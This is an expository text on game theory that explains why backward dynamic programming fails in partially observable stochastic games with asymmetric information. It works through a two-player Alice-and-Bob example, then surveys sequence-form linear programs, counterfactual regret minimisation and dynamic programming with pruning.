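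Alice earns a bonus $c$ if she picks $+1$. She also earns 2 if $X_2 = +1$ and Bob chooses up, and 1 if $X_2 = -1$ and Bob chooses down. Bob loses whatever Alice earns, so he would like to choose down when $X_2 = +1$ and up when $X_2 = -1$. Tang and colleagues allow any bonus between 0 and 1/3. With $c = 1/6$, Alice's payoffs are:

| $X_1$ | Alice picks | $X_2$ | Bob chooses up | Bob chooses down |
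|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | 13/6 | 1/6 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | 1/6 | 7/6 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 0 |

This game is a POSG in which a player with nothing to decide has only one action. An extra first stage, in which nobody has a choice, lets Alice observe $X_1$ before she moves.

Let $p$ be the probability that Alice picks $+1$ when $X_1 = +1$, and $q$ the probability that she picks $+1$ when $X_1 = -1$. Let $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ be the probabilities that Bob chooses up after seeing $+1$ and $-1$. The game has exactly one equilibrium:

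$$p = \tfrac13, \quad q = \tfrac23, \quad \beta_+ = \tfrac16, \quad \beta_- = \tfrac12.$$

Its value is 3/4. To check this, suppose first that Bob plays his part. When $X_1 = +1$, Alice expects $\frac16 \cdot \frac{13}{6} + \frac56 \cdot \frac16 = \frac12$ from picking $+1$ and the same from picking $-1$. When $X_1 = -1$, she expects 1 from either pick. So she averages 3/4 whatever she does.

Now suppose that Alice plays her part. After either pick, the probability that $X_2 = +1$ is 1/3, so Bob loses an average of $2 \cdot \frac13 = \frac23$ if he plays up and $1 \cdot \frac23 = \frac23$ if he plays down. Alice picks $+1$ half the time, so her average bonus is 1/12. Whatever Bob does, he loses $\frac23 + \frac1{12} = \frac34$ on average.

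The equilibrium is unique because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Any other equilibrium strategy for Alice would also have to be in equilibrium with Bob's strategy above. He uses both actions after both picks, so he must be indifferent after both. This requires $2p = q$ and $2(1 - q) = 1 - p$, and the only solution is $p = 1/3$, $q = 2/3$. In the same way, any equilibrium strategy for Bob must leave Alice indifferent for both values of $X_1$:

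$$c + 2\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-, \qquad c + 1 - \beta_+ = 2\beta_-.$$

The only solution is $\beta_+ = \frac13 - c$ and $\beta_- = \frac13 + c$, and the value for a general bonus is $\frac23 + \frac{c}{2}$. Bob sees both picks with positive probability, so the difficulties below do not come from histories that play never reaches.

### The players have no belief in common

When Bob moves, Alice knows $X_2$ but he does not. Bellman's recursion requires a value for every situation in which the last stage can start, so we first have to define these situations.

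In Shapley's stochastic games, both players see the state. If Bob could see $X_2$ here, he would choose down after $+1$ and up after $-1$, and both states would be worth 0. Alice would then always pick $+1$ to get the bonus, and the game would be worth 1/6. Its actual value is 3/4, because Alice benefits from Bob not seeing $X_2$.

Beliefs do not immediately help, because Alice and Bob each have their own. Alice is certain of $X_2$, so her belief leads to the same wrong answer as the state. Bob's belief determines his best action, but Alice moves first and has to predict his reply. If she has seen $X_1 = +1$, she has to work out what Bob will believe after each of her possible picks. That depends on what he thinks she would have done if $X_1$ had been $-1$, even though she knows it was not.

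Bernstein and colleagues say that dynamic programming is difficult to extend from one player to several because the players lack a shared belief state. They avoid this problem by giving each player a belief about the state and the other players' remaining policy trees. Beliefs about the other players' histories lead instead to the nested beliefs of interactive POMDPs, and Garrido-Merchán notes that this hierarchy has no finite summary in general.

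Backward recursion also cannot solve the tree below a single node on its own, because that tree splits Bob's information set. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) therefore defines a subgame as a forest, a group of trees that includes, for each of its nodes, every node a player might confuse with it. This game has two such forests, one for each pick. Each has two roots, and solving it requires the roots' probabilities, which the rules of the game do not determine.

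Backward recursion would work if Alice could not see $X_1$ either. Then $X_2$ would be equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever she picked, and Bob's belief would always be 1/2. He would lose 1 by choosing up and 1/2 by choosing down, so he would choose down. Alice would pick $+1$, and the value of the game would be $\frac16 + \frac12 = \frac23$. Seeing $X_1$ is worth only $\frac34 - \frac23 = \frac1{12}$ to Alice, but it makes Bob's belief depend on her strategy.

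### Each stage needs the other to be solved first

Let $b_+$ and $b_-$ be Bob's probabilities that $X_2 = +1$ after seeing $+1$ and $-1$. Bayes' rule gives

$$b_+ = \frac{p}{p + q}, \qquad b_- = \frac{1 - q}{(1 - q) + (1 - p)}.$$

In a POMDP, the player's own action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, but Alice's stay in Bob's update because they depend on $X_1$, which he is trying to infer.

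Bob loses $2b$ if he chooses up and $1 - b$ if he chooses down, so he should choose up when $b$ is below 1/3 and down when it is above. We need $p$ and $q$ to solve the last stage, but we can't find them without knowing how Bob replies, which is the solution of the last stage.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) calls this the backward dependence problem and illustrates it with an even simpler game. One player chooses a side of a coin, and a second player, who does not see the choice, tries to choose the same side. If the first player chooses heads with probability $p$, the second player's best action is worth $\max(p, 1 - p)$, and computing this value requires knowing $p$. The two players want the same thing, so the problem does not come from a conflict of interest.

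If Bob tries to break the circle by guessing Alice's strategy, she may be able to exploit his response. Suppose he assumes that she picks at random, with $p = q = 1/2$. Then $b_+ = b_- = 1/2$, and he always chooses down. If his assumption is right, he loses only 7/12, which is less than the value of the game. But if Bob always chooses down, Alice can do better by always picking the opposite of $X_1$, so that $X_2$ is always $-1$. She then earns 1 when $X_1 = +1$ and 7/6 when $X_1 = -1$, and Bob loses 13/12 on average.

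Updating the guess does not help. If Alice always picks the opposite of $X_1$, Bob should always choose up. Alice should then always pick the same number as $X_1$, which earns her 25/12 on average. Bob should then always choose down, which brings us back to the start. The updates repeat this cycle forever and never come near the equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) calls the dependence of beliefs on past strategies the essential impediment to backward induction in games of this kind. It proves that a backward procedure finds an equilibrium if beliefs based on common information do not depend on the strategies. In the game above, the common information is Alice's pick. Bob has no private information, so his belief is the common-information belief.

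Nayyar and colleagues also explain why the recursion cannot use beliefs that depend on strategies. Suppose Bob expects the equilibrium strategy and therefore gives $X_2 = +1$ a probability of 1/3. If Alice secretly switches to picking the opposite of $X_1$, Bob's belief is still 1/3, but the true probability is 0. Alice has no later decisions in this game, but in a longer one her best plan would depend on both numbers, because Bob's belief governs what he does and the true probability governs the payoffs. Her best reply to a strategy that uses only the common-information belief may therefore need to use more than that belief, so the belief no longer works as the state of a recursion.

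Researchers still often look for cases of such games where beliefs can be computed before strategies. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) instead allows beliefs and strategies to depend on each other, and presents an algorithm that computes the beliefs and the equilibrium strategies jointly. It covers two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

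### The value can still be found backwards

In the zero-sum case there is a way out of the circle, at least for the value. We can leave Bob's belief as an unknown and write his loss in the last stage as a function of it:

$$W(b) = \min(2b, 1 - b).$$

This function rises from 0 at $b = 0$ to a peak of 2/3 at $b = 1/3$, and then falls back to 0 at $b = 1$. Alice's expected payoff, if Bob replies optimally to $p$ and $q$, is the bonus plus the average of $W$ over her two picks:

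$$F(p, q) = \Pr(+1)\,\big[c + W(b_+)\big] + \Pr(-1)\, W(b_-).$$

With $\Pr(+1) = (p + q)/2$ and the formulas for the beliefs, this becomes

$$F(p, q) = \tfrac{c}{2}(p + q) + \min\!\big(p, \tfrac{q}{2}\big) + \min\!\big(1 - q, \tfrac{1 - p}{2}\big).$$

The last-stage part is largest when both beliefs are 1/3. This happens only at $p = 1/3$, $q = 2/3$, where $F = \frac1{12} + \frac13 + \frac13 = \frac34$.

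Alice could collect the bonus more often, but her total payoff would fall. Suppose she moves a fraction $t$ of the way from this strategy to always picking $+1$. She gains $ct/2$ from the bonus, but the belief $b_+$ rises above 1/3 while $b_-$ stays at 1/3, which lowers her payoff by $t/6$. With $c = 1/6$, she loses $t/12$ overall, so she gets 2/3 if she always picks $+1$. The change would raise her payoff if $c$ were greater than 1/3, which is why the game needs a smaller bonus. No other strategy gives her more than 3/4 either, because Bob's equilibrium strategy limits her to 3/4 whatever she does, and his optimal reply can only lower her payoff further.

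In this calculation Bob replies as if Alice had told him $p$ and $q$, which she does not do in the real game. The value is still correct, because $F(p, q)$ is Alice's payoff from a strategy against the reply that is worst for her, and by the minimax theorem the largest such payoff is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy secures this value against every reply, so Alice loses nothing by announcing it.

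In longer games, the analogue of Alice's $(p, q)$ is the occupancy state, the whole distribution over states and histories that past decision rules have produced. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) point out in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* that the occupancy state restores Bellman's principle for the zero-sum value, even though neither player observes it.

### The value does not determine Bob's strategy

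The recursion also yields Alice's strategy, since $F$ has only one maximum. For Bob, it says only that he should minimise his loss at $b = 1/3$, and there up and down both cost 2/3. Every mixture is optimal for him in the last stage, after either pick. Against Alice's equilibrium strategy, every one of these mixtures loses exactly 3/4. Against an Alice who responds to Bob's strategy, the results are very different:

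| Bob's strategy | Probability of up after $+1$ | Probability of up after $-1$ | Loss against Alice's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 0 | 0 | 13/12 |
| Always up | 1 | 1 | 25/12 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 13/12 |
| Equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A program that computes the correct value and breaks ties in favour of up would have Bob always choose up, which is his worst strategy. His loss against a best response is a convex function of $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, so it is largest at one of his four pure strategies, and the three other than always up lose at most 7/6.

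Sokota and colleagues call this the non-correspondence problem. They prove that an equilibrium of the announced game, in which players announce their decision rules as they play, may correspond to maximally exploitable strategies in the original game. In the announced game, Bob can safely choose up when there is a tie. If Alice moves towards picking the same number as $X_1$, he sees the change in her probabilities, finds that $b$ is now above 1/3, and switches to down. In the original game, he sees only her pick and keeps choosing up. The later player can be careless in the announced game because the earlier player cannot punish it.

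Having the right distribution at the start of the last stage is therefore not enough. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives an example of a subgame that starts from the distribution produced by an optimal policy for the whole game. Every policy is optimal in that subgame, but many are not optimal in the full game. Sokota and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs double if either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Against this strategy, every reply has the same expected payoff, including always playing rock, which an opponent can beat by always playing paper.

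To find Bob's strategy, we have to look at his loss against a best-responding Alice:

$$L(\beta_+, \beta_-) = \tfrac12 \max\!\big(\tfrac16 + 2\beta_+,\; 1 - \beta_-\big) + \tfrac12 \max\!\big(\tfrac76 - \beta_+,\; 2\beta_-\big).$$

Each maximum contains both of Bob's probabilities, because Alice compares her payoffs from the two picks. How often Bob should choose up after $+1$ therefore depends on what he would do after $-1$, even though he knows when he moves that she did not pick $-1$. He has to choose the two replies together, as if before the game, which a recursion that treats the two situations separately cannot do.

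Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the same dependence with a coin that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can sell the coin or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Selling is worth 0.50 to player 1 if the coin landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails. Player 2 should then guess heads with probability 1/4, which makes playing on worth as much as selling in both cases. If we swap the two sale prices, player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4, even though the part of the game where player 2 guesses is unchanged, since the sale prices apply only when player 1 sells.

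### One belief, two different replies

This game has no equilibrium in which players act only on the common-information belief and their own private information, so a better rule for breaking Bob's ties is not enough. In a POMDP, by contrast, a player can always act optimally on the belief alone.

Alice must play $p = 1/3$, $q = 2/3$ in any equilibrium, so Bob's correct belief is 1/3 after either pick. He has no private information, so a rule that depends only on the belief makes him choose up with the same probability after both picks. But his only equilibrium strategy uses different probabilities, $\beta_+ = 1/6$ and $\beta_- = 1/2$.

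Suppose Bob chooses up with the same probability $\beta$ after both picks. When $X_1 = +1$, Alice gets the larger of $\frac16 + 2\beta$ and $1 - \beta$. When $X_1 = -1$, she gets the larger of $\frac76 - \beta$ and $2\beta$. The average is smallest at $\beta = 5/18$, where she gets 13/18 in the first case and 16/18 in the second. Bob then loses 29/36 on average, which is 1/18 more than the value of the game. For a general bonus $c$, the excess is $c/3$. Without the bonus, Bob would choose up with probability 1/3 after both picks in equilibrium, and a rule based on beliefs would be enough.

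Bob's strategy has to depend on the bonus, even though Alice has already received it when he moves. The situations after $+1$ and after $-1$ are then identical in every respect that affects his future payoffs. But if he played the same way in both, the bonus would make Alice prefer $+1$. He has to choose up less often after $+1$, so that her total reward for picking it is no higher than for picking $-1$.

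*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) proves that equilibria based on common information exist in games whose players cannot influence the state and have no private values, and conjectures that they exist in general. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) with a three-stage version of the game. The strategies they considered could use the latest public actions as well as the belief, so they put an empty stage between Alice's move and Bob's, after which her pick no longer counted as recent. Adding more empty stages extends the counterexample to strategies that can use public actions from further back.

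If Bob acts on the belief, he can still play a best response, but he cannot choose among his best responses in the way that keeps Alice mixing. An earlier example by Maskin and Tirole also relied on information with no bearing on future payoffs. According to the 2024 paper, it is an open problem whether some other summary of histories that, like this belief, depends on the strategies always leaves at least one equilibrium.

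The result concerns exact equilibria. Suppose Alice raises $p$ by 0.01, to about 0.343, and leaves $q$ at 2/3. Bob's beliefs become about 0.340 after $+1$ and 0.337 after $-1$. Because they now differ, a rule based on beliefs can have him choose up with probability 1/6 at the higher belief and 1/2 at the lower one. Alice still cannot gain by deviating, because Bob replies as he does in the exact equilibrium, and Bob could gain only about 0.004 by switching to his best response. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a small enough change to $p$ gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium based on beliefs. But such a rule is fragile, because Bob's behaviour must change sharply between two almost equal beliefs. A program that rounds beliefs to two decimal places would treat both as 0.34.

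### What blocks the value and what blocks the strategy

Backward dependence and non-correspondence are separate problems, as changing Bob's payoff shows. If he had the same payoff as Alice, his best reply would still depend on her strategy, so backward dependence would remain. But if Alice announced her decision rule, the two could reach the best joint payoff of 25/12, with Alice always picking the same number as $X_1$ and Bob always choosing up. Ties would not be a problem, because neither player can gain by deviating from a joint strategy that achieves the highest possible shared payoff. This is consistent with Sokota and colleagues' finding that announcing policies is enough for games with a common payoff but not for zero-sum games.

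The team version has another equilibrium, worth only 13/12, in which Alice always picks the opposite of $X_1$ and Bob always chooses down. Outside zero-sum games, a stage may therefore have several equilibrium values to pass back.

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes values from strategies in its definition of a lossless reduction from one game to another. The reduction must preserve the expected payoff of every pair of strategies and match the equilibria of the two games with one another. It must also give the players no information they lacked in the original game. Announcing decision rules in Alice and Bob's game leaves the value at 3/4 but adds equilibria in which Bob always chooses up or always chooses down.

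The table lists the failures in their general form. Anything that prevents the recursion from computing values also prevents it from computing strategies, because without values it has nothing to optimise, but some obstacles affect only the strategies.

| Failure | General form | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No shared belief | Players with different private histories have different beliefs, so no one player's belief about the state can index the continuation values for all of them | The value and the strategies |
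| Backward dependence | The distribution over states and histories at a late stage depends on earlier decision rules, and the best earlier rules depend on late play | The value and the strategies |
| Several equilibrium values | Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria of a late stage can give different continuation values | A single value to pass back |
| Non-correspondence | A reply can be optimal against the correct distribution at a late stage and still be exploitable in the whole game | The strategies of players who move later, even when the value is known |
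| One belief, several replies | Equilibrium can require different behaviour at histories that lead to the same belief | Any exact equilibrium in which players act on beliefs alone |

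## Solving the whole game without a recursion on states

Backward recursion fails for Alice and Bob because it splits the game between her move and his, and neither part can be solved without the other. We can instead solve the whole game at once. A finite-horizon POSG is a finite game tree in which each player has finitely many private histories, and an equilibrium is a solution to a finite list of conditions on the whole tree. Methods that solve these conditions together need no belief or other summary of the past, make no assumption about who observes what, and return strategies as well as values. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) note in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* that solvers for finite-horizon POSGs typically work this way and do not rely on Bellman's principle.

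### Writing out every plan

The most direct method has each player choose a whole policy tree before play begins. A table called the normal form then lists the expected payoffs for every combination of trees. In Alice and Bob's game, with a bonus of 1/6, each player has four plans, and Alice's expected payoffs are:

| Alice's plan | Bob: always up | Bob: up after +1, down after −1 | Bob: down after +1, up after −1 | Bob: always down |
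|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick +1 | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always pick −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pick the same number as $X_1$ | 25/12 | 13/12 | 13/12 | 1/12 |
| Pick the opposite of $X_1$ | 1/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 | 13/12 |

The matrix entries depend only on the rules of the game and the two plans, not on Bob's belief about $X_2$, so the circular dependence between his belief and Alice's strategy does not arise. A linear program gives an equilibrium strategy for Alice by choosing the row probabilities that make her smallest column average as large as possible. One solution gives probability 1/3 to each of always picking +1, always picking −1 and picking the opposite of $X_1$. Every column then averages 3/4, the value of the game.

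The drawback is the size of the table. A player has

$$|A_i|^{(|O_i|^t - 1)/(|O_i| - 1)}$$

policy trees with $t$ stages. With two actions and two observations, a two-player table at horizon 4 already has over a billion cells. *State Uncertainty*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on decision-making, describes this method as typically extremely expensive.

### The sequence form

The table is so large because it lists every combination of choices at different histories as a separate plan, although a player reaches only one history per stage in any one play. The sequence form avoids this by describing a strategy in terms of the player's sequences of moves. Several people found the idea independently, starting with Romanovskii in 1962, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed efficient algorithms from it in the 1990s.

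For a private history $h$ of player 1 and an action $a$ available there, the realisation weight $x(ha)$ is the product of the probabilities that player 1's strategy gives to the player's own actions in $h$ and to $a$. It does not include the probabilities of chance events or of the other player's actions. If player 1 listens with probability 0.6 and then, having heard the tiger on the right, opens the left door with probability 0.5, the weight of that sequence is 0.3.

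The weights of a strategy satisfy simple linear equations. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each history $h$, the weights of the possible next actions add up to the weight of the sequence that led there:

$$\sum_a x(ha) = x(\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is $h$ without its last observation. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations come from a strategy, which we recover by dividing $x(ha)$ by $x(\bar h)$. This relies on perfect recall, which ensures that only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each history.

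The hidden state disappears into the coefficients of the payoff. Let $c(s, h_1, h_2)$ be chance's contribution to the probability that the state is $s$ and the players have histories $h_1$ and $h_2$. It starts at $b_0(s)$, and each stage multiplies it by $P$ and sums over the old state. Define

$$A(h_1 a_1, h_2 a_2) = \sum_s c(s, h_1, h_2)\, R_1(s, a_1, a_2).$$

If player 2's weights are $y$, player 1's expected total reward is the sum of $x(h_1a_1)\, A(h_1a_1, h_2a_2)\, y(h_2a_2)$ over all pairs of sequences of equal length. This payoff is linear in $x$ for fixed $y$ and in $y$ for fixed $x$, whereas the same payoff written with action probabilities contains long products of the probabilities of one player's own choices.

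With two actions and two observations for each of two players, the sizes compare as follows:

| Horizon | Policy trees per player | Cells in the normal form | Sequences per player | Payoff coefficients in the sequence form (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 10 | 68 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 42 | 1,092 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion | 170 | 17,476 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 682 | 279,620 |

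### One linear program for a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, player 1 wants weights $x$ that do well against the worst reply. For a fixed $x$, finding that reply is a linear program in $y$. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel uses the fact that a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever both have feasible solutions. Replacing player 2's minimisation with its dual therefore turns "maximise the minimum" into one maximisation.

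The dual has a variable $w(h)$ for each private history $h$ of player 2. The whole program is to maximise $w(\varnothing)$ subject to the equations for $x$ and, for every history $h$ and action $a$ of player 2,

$$w(h) \le \sum_{h_1, a_1} x(h_1a_1)\, A(h_1a_1, ha) + \sum_o w(hao),$$

with $w = 0$ after the last stage. These inequalities are the Bellman conditions of player 2's best-response problem, with the probabilities left unnormalised. In the best-response POMDP, player 1's strategy has to be fixed before anyone can solve them. Here $x$ is a variable, and the program finds it together with the values of player 2's histories. The size of the program is linear in the size of the game tree.

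For Alice, with $p$ and $q$ her probabilities of picking +1 when $X_1$ is +1 and −1, the program maximises $w_+ + w_-$ subject to

$$w_+ \le \tfrac{13p + q}{12}, \quad w_+ \le \tfrac{p + 7q}{12}, \quad w_- \le 1 - q, \quad w_- \le \tfrac{1 - p}{2}.$$

Each pair of inequalities covers Bob's two replies to one of her picks. The solution is $p = 1/3$, $q = 2/3$, with $w_+ = 5/12$ and $w_- = 1/3$, which add up to 3/4.

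The dual program finds Bob's strategy. It minimises $m_+ + m_-$, which has one number for each value of $X_1$, subject to

$$m_+ \ge \tfrac1{12} + \beta_+, \quad m_+ \ge \tfrac{1 - \beta_-}{2}, \quad m_- \ge \tfrac7{12} - \tfrac{\beta_+}{2}, \quad m_- \ge \beta_-.$$

The program's only solution is $\beta_+ = 1/6$ and $\beta_- = 1/2$, the replies that a stage-by-stage recursion could not identify. The program finds them because it solves for both of Bob's probabilities together, under constraints that compare Alice's two picks.

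The result is a Nash equilibrium, so it may prescribe poor choices at histories that play never reaches. For two players whose interests are not directly opposed, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel wrote the equilibrium conditions as a linear complementarity problem, in which each sequence must either have zero weight or be part of a best reply. With three players, the payoff contains products of three weights, so the best-reply conditions are no longer linear in the other players' weights. For teams, *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* replaces policy trees with sequences and uses a program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

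### Learning an equilibrium by counting regrets

Linear programs became impractical for the largest games, such as poker. In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores only a few numbers for each private history and action. Two simulated players play the game repeatedly and adjust their strategies after every round. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout.

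Checking every strategy would again run into the number of policy trees, so the method splits regret up by private history. The counterfactual value $v(h, a)$ is the expected remaining reward of taking $a$ at $h$ and then following the current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the player to $h$ if the player were trying to get there. Because the player's own probabilities are left out, a history that the player currently avoids still gets a meaningful value. Each iteration has four steps:

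1. With both current strategies fixed, compute $v(h, a)$ for every history and action by passing through the tree.
2. Subtract the value of the current mixture at $h$, which is $\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h)\, v(h, a')$. The difference is the regret for not having played $a$.
3. Add this difference to a running total $R(h, a)$.
4. In the next iteration, play each action at $h$ with probability proportional to its total if that total is positive, and otherwise with probability zero. If no total is positive, choose uniformly at random.

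Suppose Alice and Bob begin by tossing coins at every history. Alice would have done better against these coin tosses by picking the same number as $X_1$, and Bob by choosing down, so they do that in the second iteration. Alice now regrets not picking the opposite of $X_1$. If she played a best response each time, as in the endless cycle, she would switch to it completely, but her regret totals still include the first iteration. When $X_1 = +1$, the totals are 1/6 for picking +1 and 1/4 for picking −1, so in the third iteration she picks +1 with probability 2/5. When $X_1 = -1$, the totals are 1/2 and 1/12, and she picks +1 with probability 6/7.

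Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate histories, and that the rule in the fourth step drives each of these towards zero. After $K$ iterations, the average regret per iteration is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_i\, |H_i| \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of player $i$'s payoffs and $|H_i|$ is the number of histories at which the player has a choice. In Alice and Bob's game this is about $6.13/\sqrt{K}$ for each of them, or 0.006 after a million iterations.

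The strategies in individual iterations may keep moving, but in a zero-sum game their averages converge. Let $x^k$ and $y^k$ be the weights in iteration $k$, let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their averages, and suppose each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Since the payoff $u$ is linear in each player's weights, for any strategies $x$ and $y$,

$$u(x, \bar y) - \frac1K \sum_k u(x^k, y^k) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac1K \sum_k u(x^k, y^k) - u(\bar x, y) \le \varepsilon.$$

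Adding these gives $u(x, \bar y) - u(\bar x, y) \le 2\varepsilon$. Setting $y = \bar y$ shows player 1 can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from $\bar x$, and setting $x = \bar x$ shows the same for player 2. The averages are therefore a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The middle terms cancel only because the game is zero-sum, so the argument does not carry over to games that are not.

The averages must be of realisation weights. Averaging the action probabilities at each history directly would give an iteration in which the player's own actions almost never led to that history as much influence as one in which they always did.

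Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states. They grouped similar hands together to get a smaller game with $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They also drew the cards at random in each iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. In the smaller game, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750. In the full game, an opponent who distinguishes hands that the grouping merged might win more. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, a sampling version called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation is the most popular choice when full passes through the tree take too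 much computation.

All of these methods still have to deal with the tree, which keeps two histories separate even when they leave the player in the same situation. In the one-player tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right since the player last opened a door. At stage 10 there are 19 possible beliefs, but with three actions and two observations there are $6^9$ private histories, or about ten million.

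### A recursion on sets of plans

Bernstein and colleagues published a backward recursion in 2004 that works for any finite-horizon POSG, but it passes a set of policy trees for each player from stage to stage. It does not have to settle how Bob replies before it considers Alice's move. It discards the trees that no player needs, whatever happened earlier, and keeps the rest.

Let $Q_i^t$ be the set of $t$-stage policy trees that player $i$ still has. Player $i$'s belief is a probability distribution over pairs $(s, q_{-i})$, where $s$ is the hidden state and $q_{-i}$ lists the trees that the other players will follow. The best-response POMDP used the others' past histories in place of $q_{-i}$. The belief doesn't need those histories here because the trees already specify an action for every future observation.

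The step from $t$ to $t + 1$ stages begins with an exhaustive backup, which builds every tree that consists of a first action and one tree from $Q_i^t$ for each observation. There are $|A_i|\, |Q_i^t|^{|O_i|}$ of these. Each new tree then gets a vector with one value for every state and every combination of the others' trees:

$$V_i(s, q) = R_i(s, a) + \sum_{s', o} P(s', o \mid s, a)\, V_i(s', q^o),$$

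where $q$ is the whole combination of trees, $a$ contains their first actions and $q^o$ contains the subtrees that follow the joint observation $o$.

The algorithm then prunes. It deletes a tree $q_i$ if, at every belief, some other remaining tree is at least as good. By linear programming duality, this is the same as the existence of one probability distribution $\lambda$ over the other trees with

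$$\sum_{q'_i \ne q_i} \lambda(q'_i)\, V_i(s, q'_i, q_{-i}) \ge V_i(s, q_i, q_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } q_{-i}.$$

The distribution must be the same for all $s$ and $q_{-i}$. In the last stage of the one-player tiger problem, a player who knows where the tiger is does better to open the other door than to listen. But no single mixture of the two doors is as good as listening in both states, so the algorithm does not eliminate listening. For example, choosing a door by tossing a coin gives −45 in each state, while listening gives −1.

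Deleting a tree of player 1 removes it from player 2's beliefs. Some of player 2's trees may have been best only against that tree, and deleting them can make more of player 1's trees deletable. The algorithm cycles through the players until it can delete no more trees.

### Why pruning a subtree is safe

A strategy is very weakly dominated if some mixture of the player's other strategies does at least as well against every combination of the other players' strategies. Weak dominance also requires the mixture to do strictly better against at least one combination, and strict dominance requires it to do strictly better against all of them. Bernstein and colleagues prove that their algorithm performs iterated elimination of very weakly dominated strategies in the normal form without constructing it.

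Suppose the algorithm deletes a $k$-stage tree $q_i$ because a random draw from a distribution $\lambda$ over other $k$-stage trees is at least as good, whatever the state and the others' remaining plans. If a plan for the whole game has $q_i$ as a subtree, replacing $q_i$ with a draw from $\lambda$ gives a new plan that is at least as good from the start. The new plan randomizes partway through, but by Kuhn's theorem it is equivalent to some mixture over complete policy trees, so the original plan is very weakly dominated. Deleting $q_i$ therefore eliminates every complete plan that contains it.

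If all players have the same reward, at least one optimal joint strategy always survives, so the algorithm solves the game exactly by choosing the best surviving joint strategy for the starting distribution $b_0$.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on a team problem of this kind. Two nodes share a broadcast channel, and a message gets through only if exactly one of them sends. Each successful broadcast earns 1. Each node has a buffer for one message, which refills with probability 0.9 at one node and 0.1 at the other. After each stage, both nodes get a noisy signal of whether a message got through. The game has five states, and each player has two actions and two observations. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, a brute-force program that built all the trees completed horizon 3. The dynamic program completed horizon 4, keeping about 1% of the plans that brute force would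 have produced. When both buffers start full, the best pair of plans earns 3.89, close to the limit of one message per stage.

The gain over brute force was therefore a single stage. For the same problem, *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2009) reports that exact pruning leaves each player 6 trees at horizon 2, 20 at horizon 3 and 300 at horizon 4. The next backup would build $2 \times 300^2 = 180{,}000$ trees for each player. Each tree needs a value for every pairing of one of the five states with one of the 180,000 opposing trees, or about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ numbers per player before pruning begins.

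### What is left after pruning

The algorithm returns a set of strategies for each player, which may be as large as the original set. In the last stage of Alice and Bob's game, either reply can be best for Bob, depending on his belief, so the algorithm keeps both. It then keeps all four of Bob's plans and all four of Alice's, which leaves the full table of 16 payoffs. Buffet and colleagues accordingly describe this use of Bellman's principle as a pre-processing phase.

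The next step is to find an equilibrium of the remaining game. The program in *State Uncertainty* solves the pruned normal form and then, for simplicity, gives each player the most probable plan, though the chapter mentions drawing a plan at random as an alternative. In Alice and Bob's game, Bob's most probable plan has him choose down after +1. Whatever it has him choose after −1, this plan loses 13/12 against a best response, while the equilibrium mixture loses 3/4.

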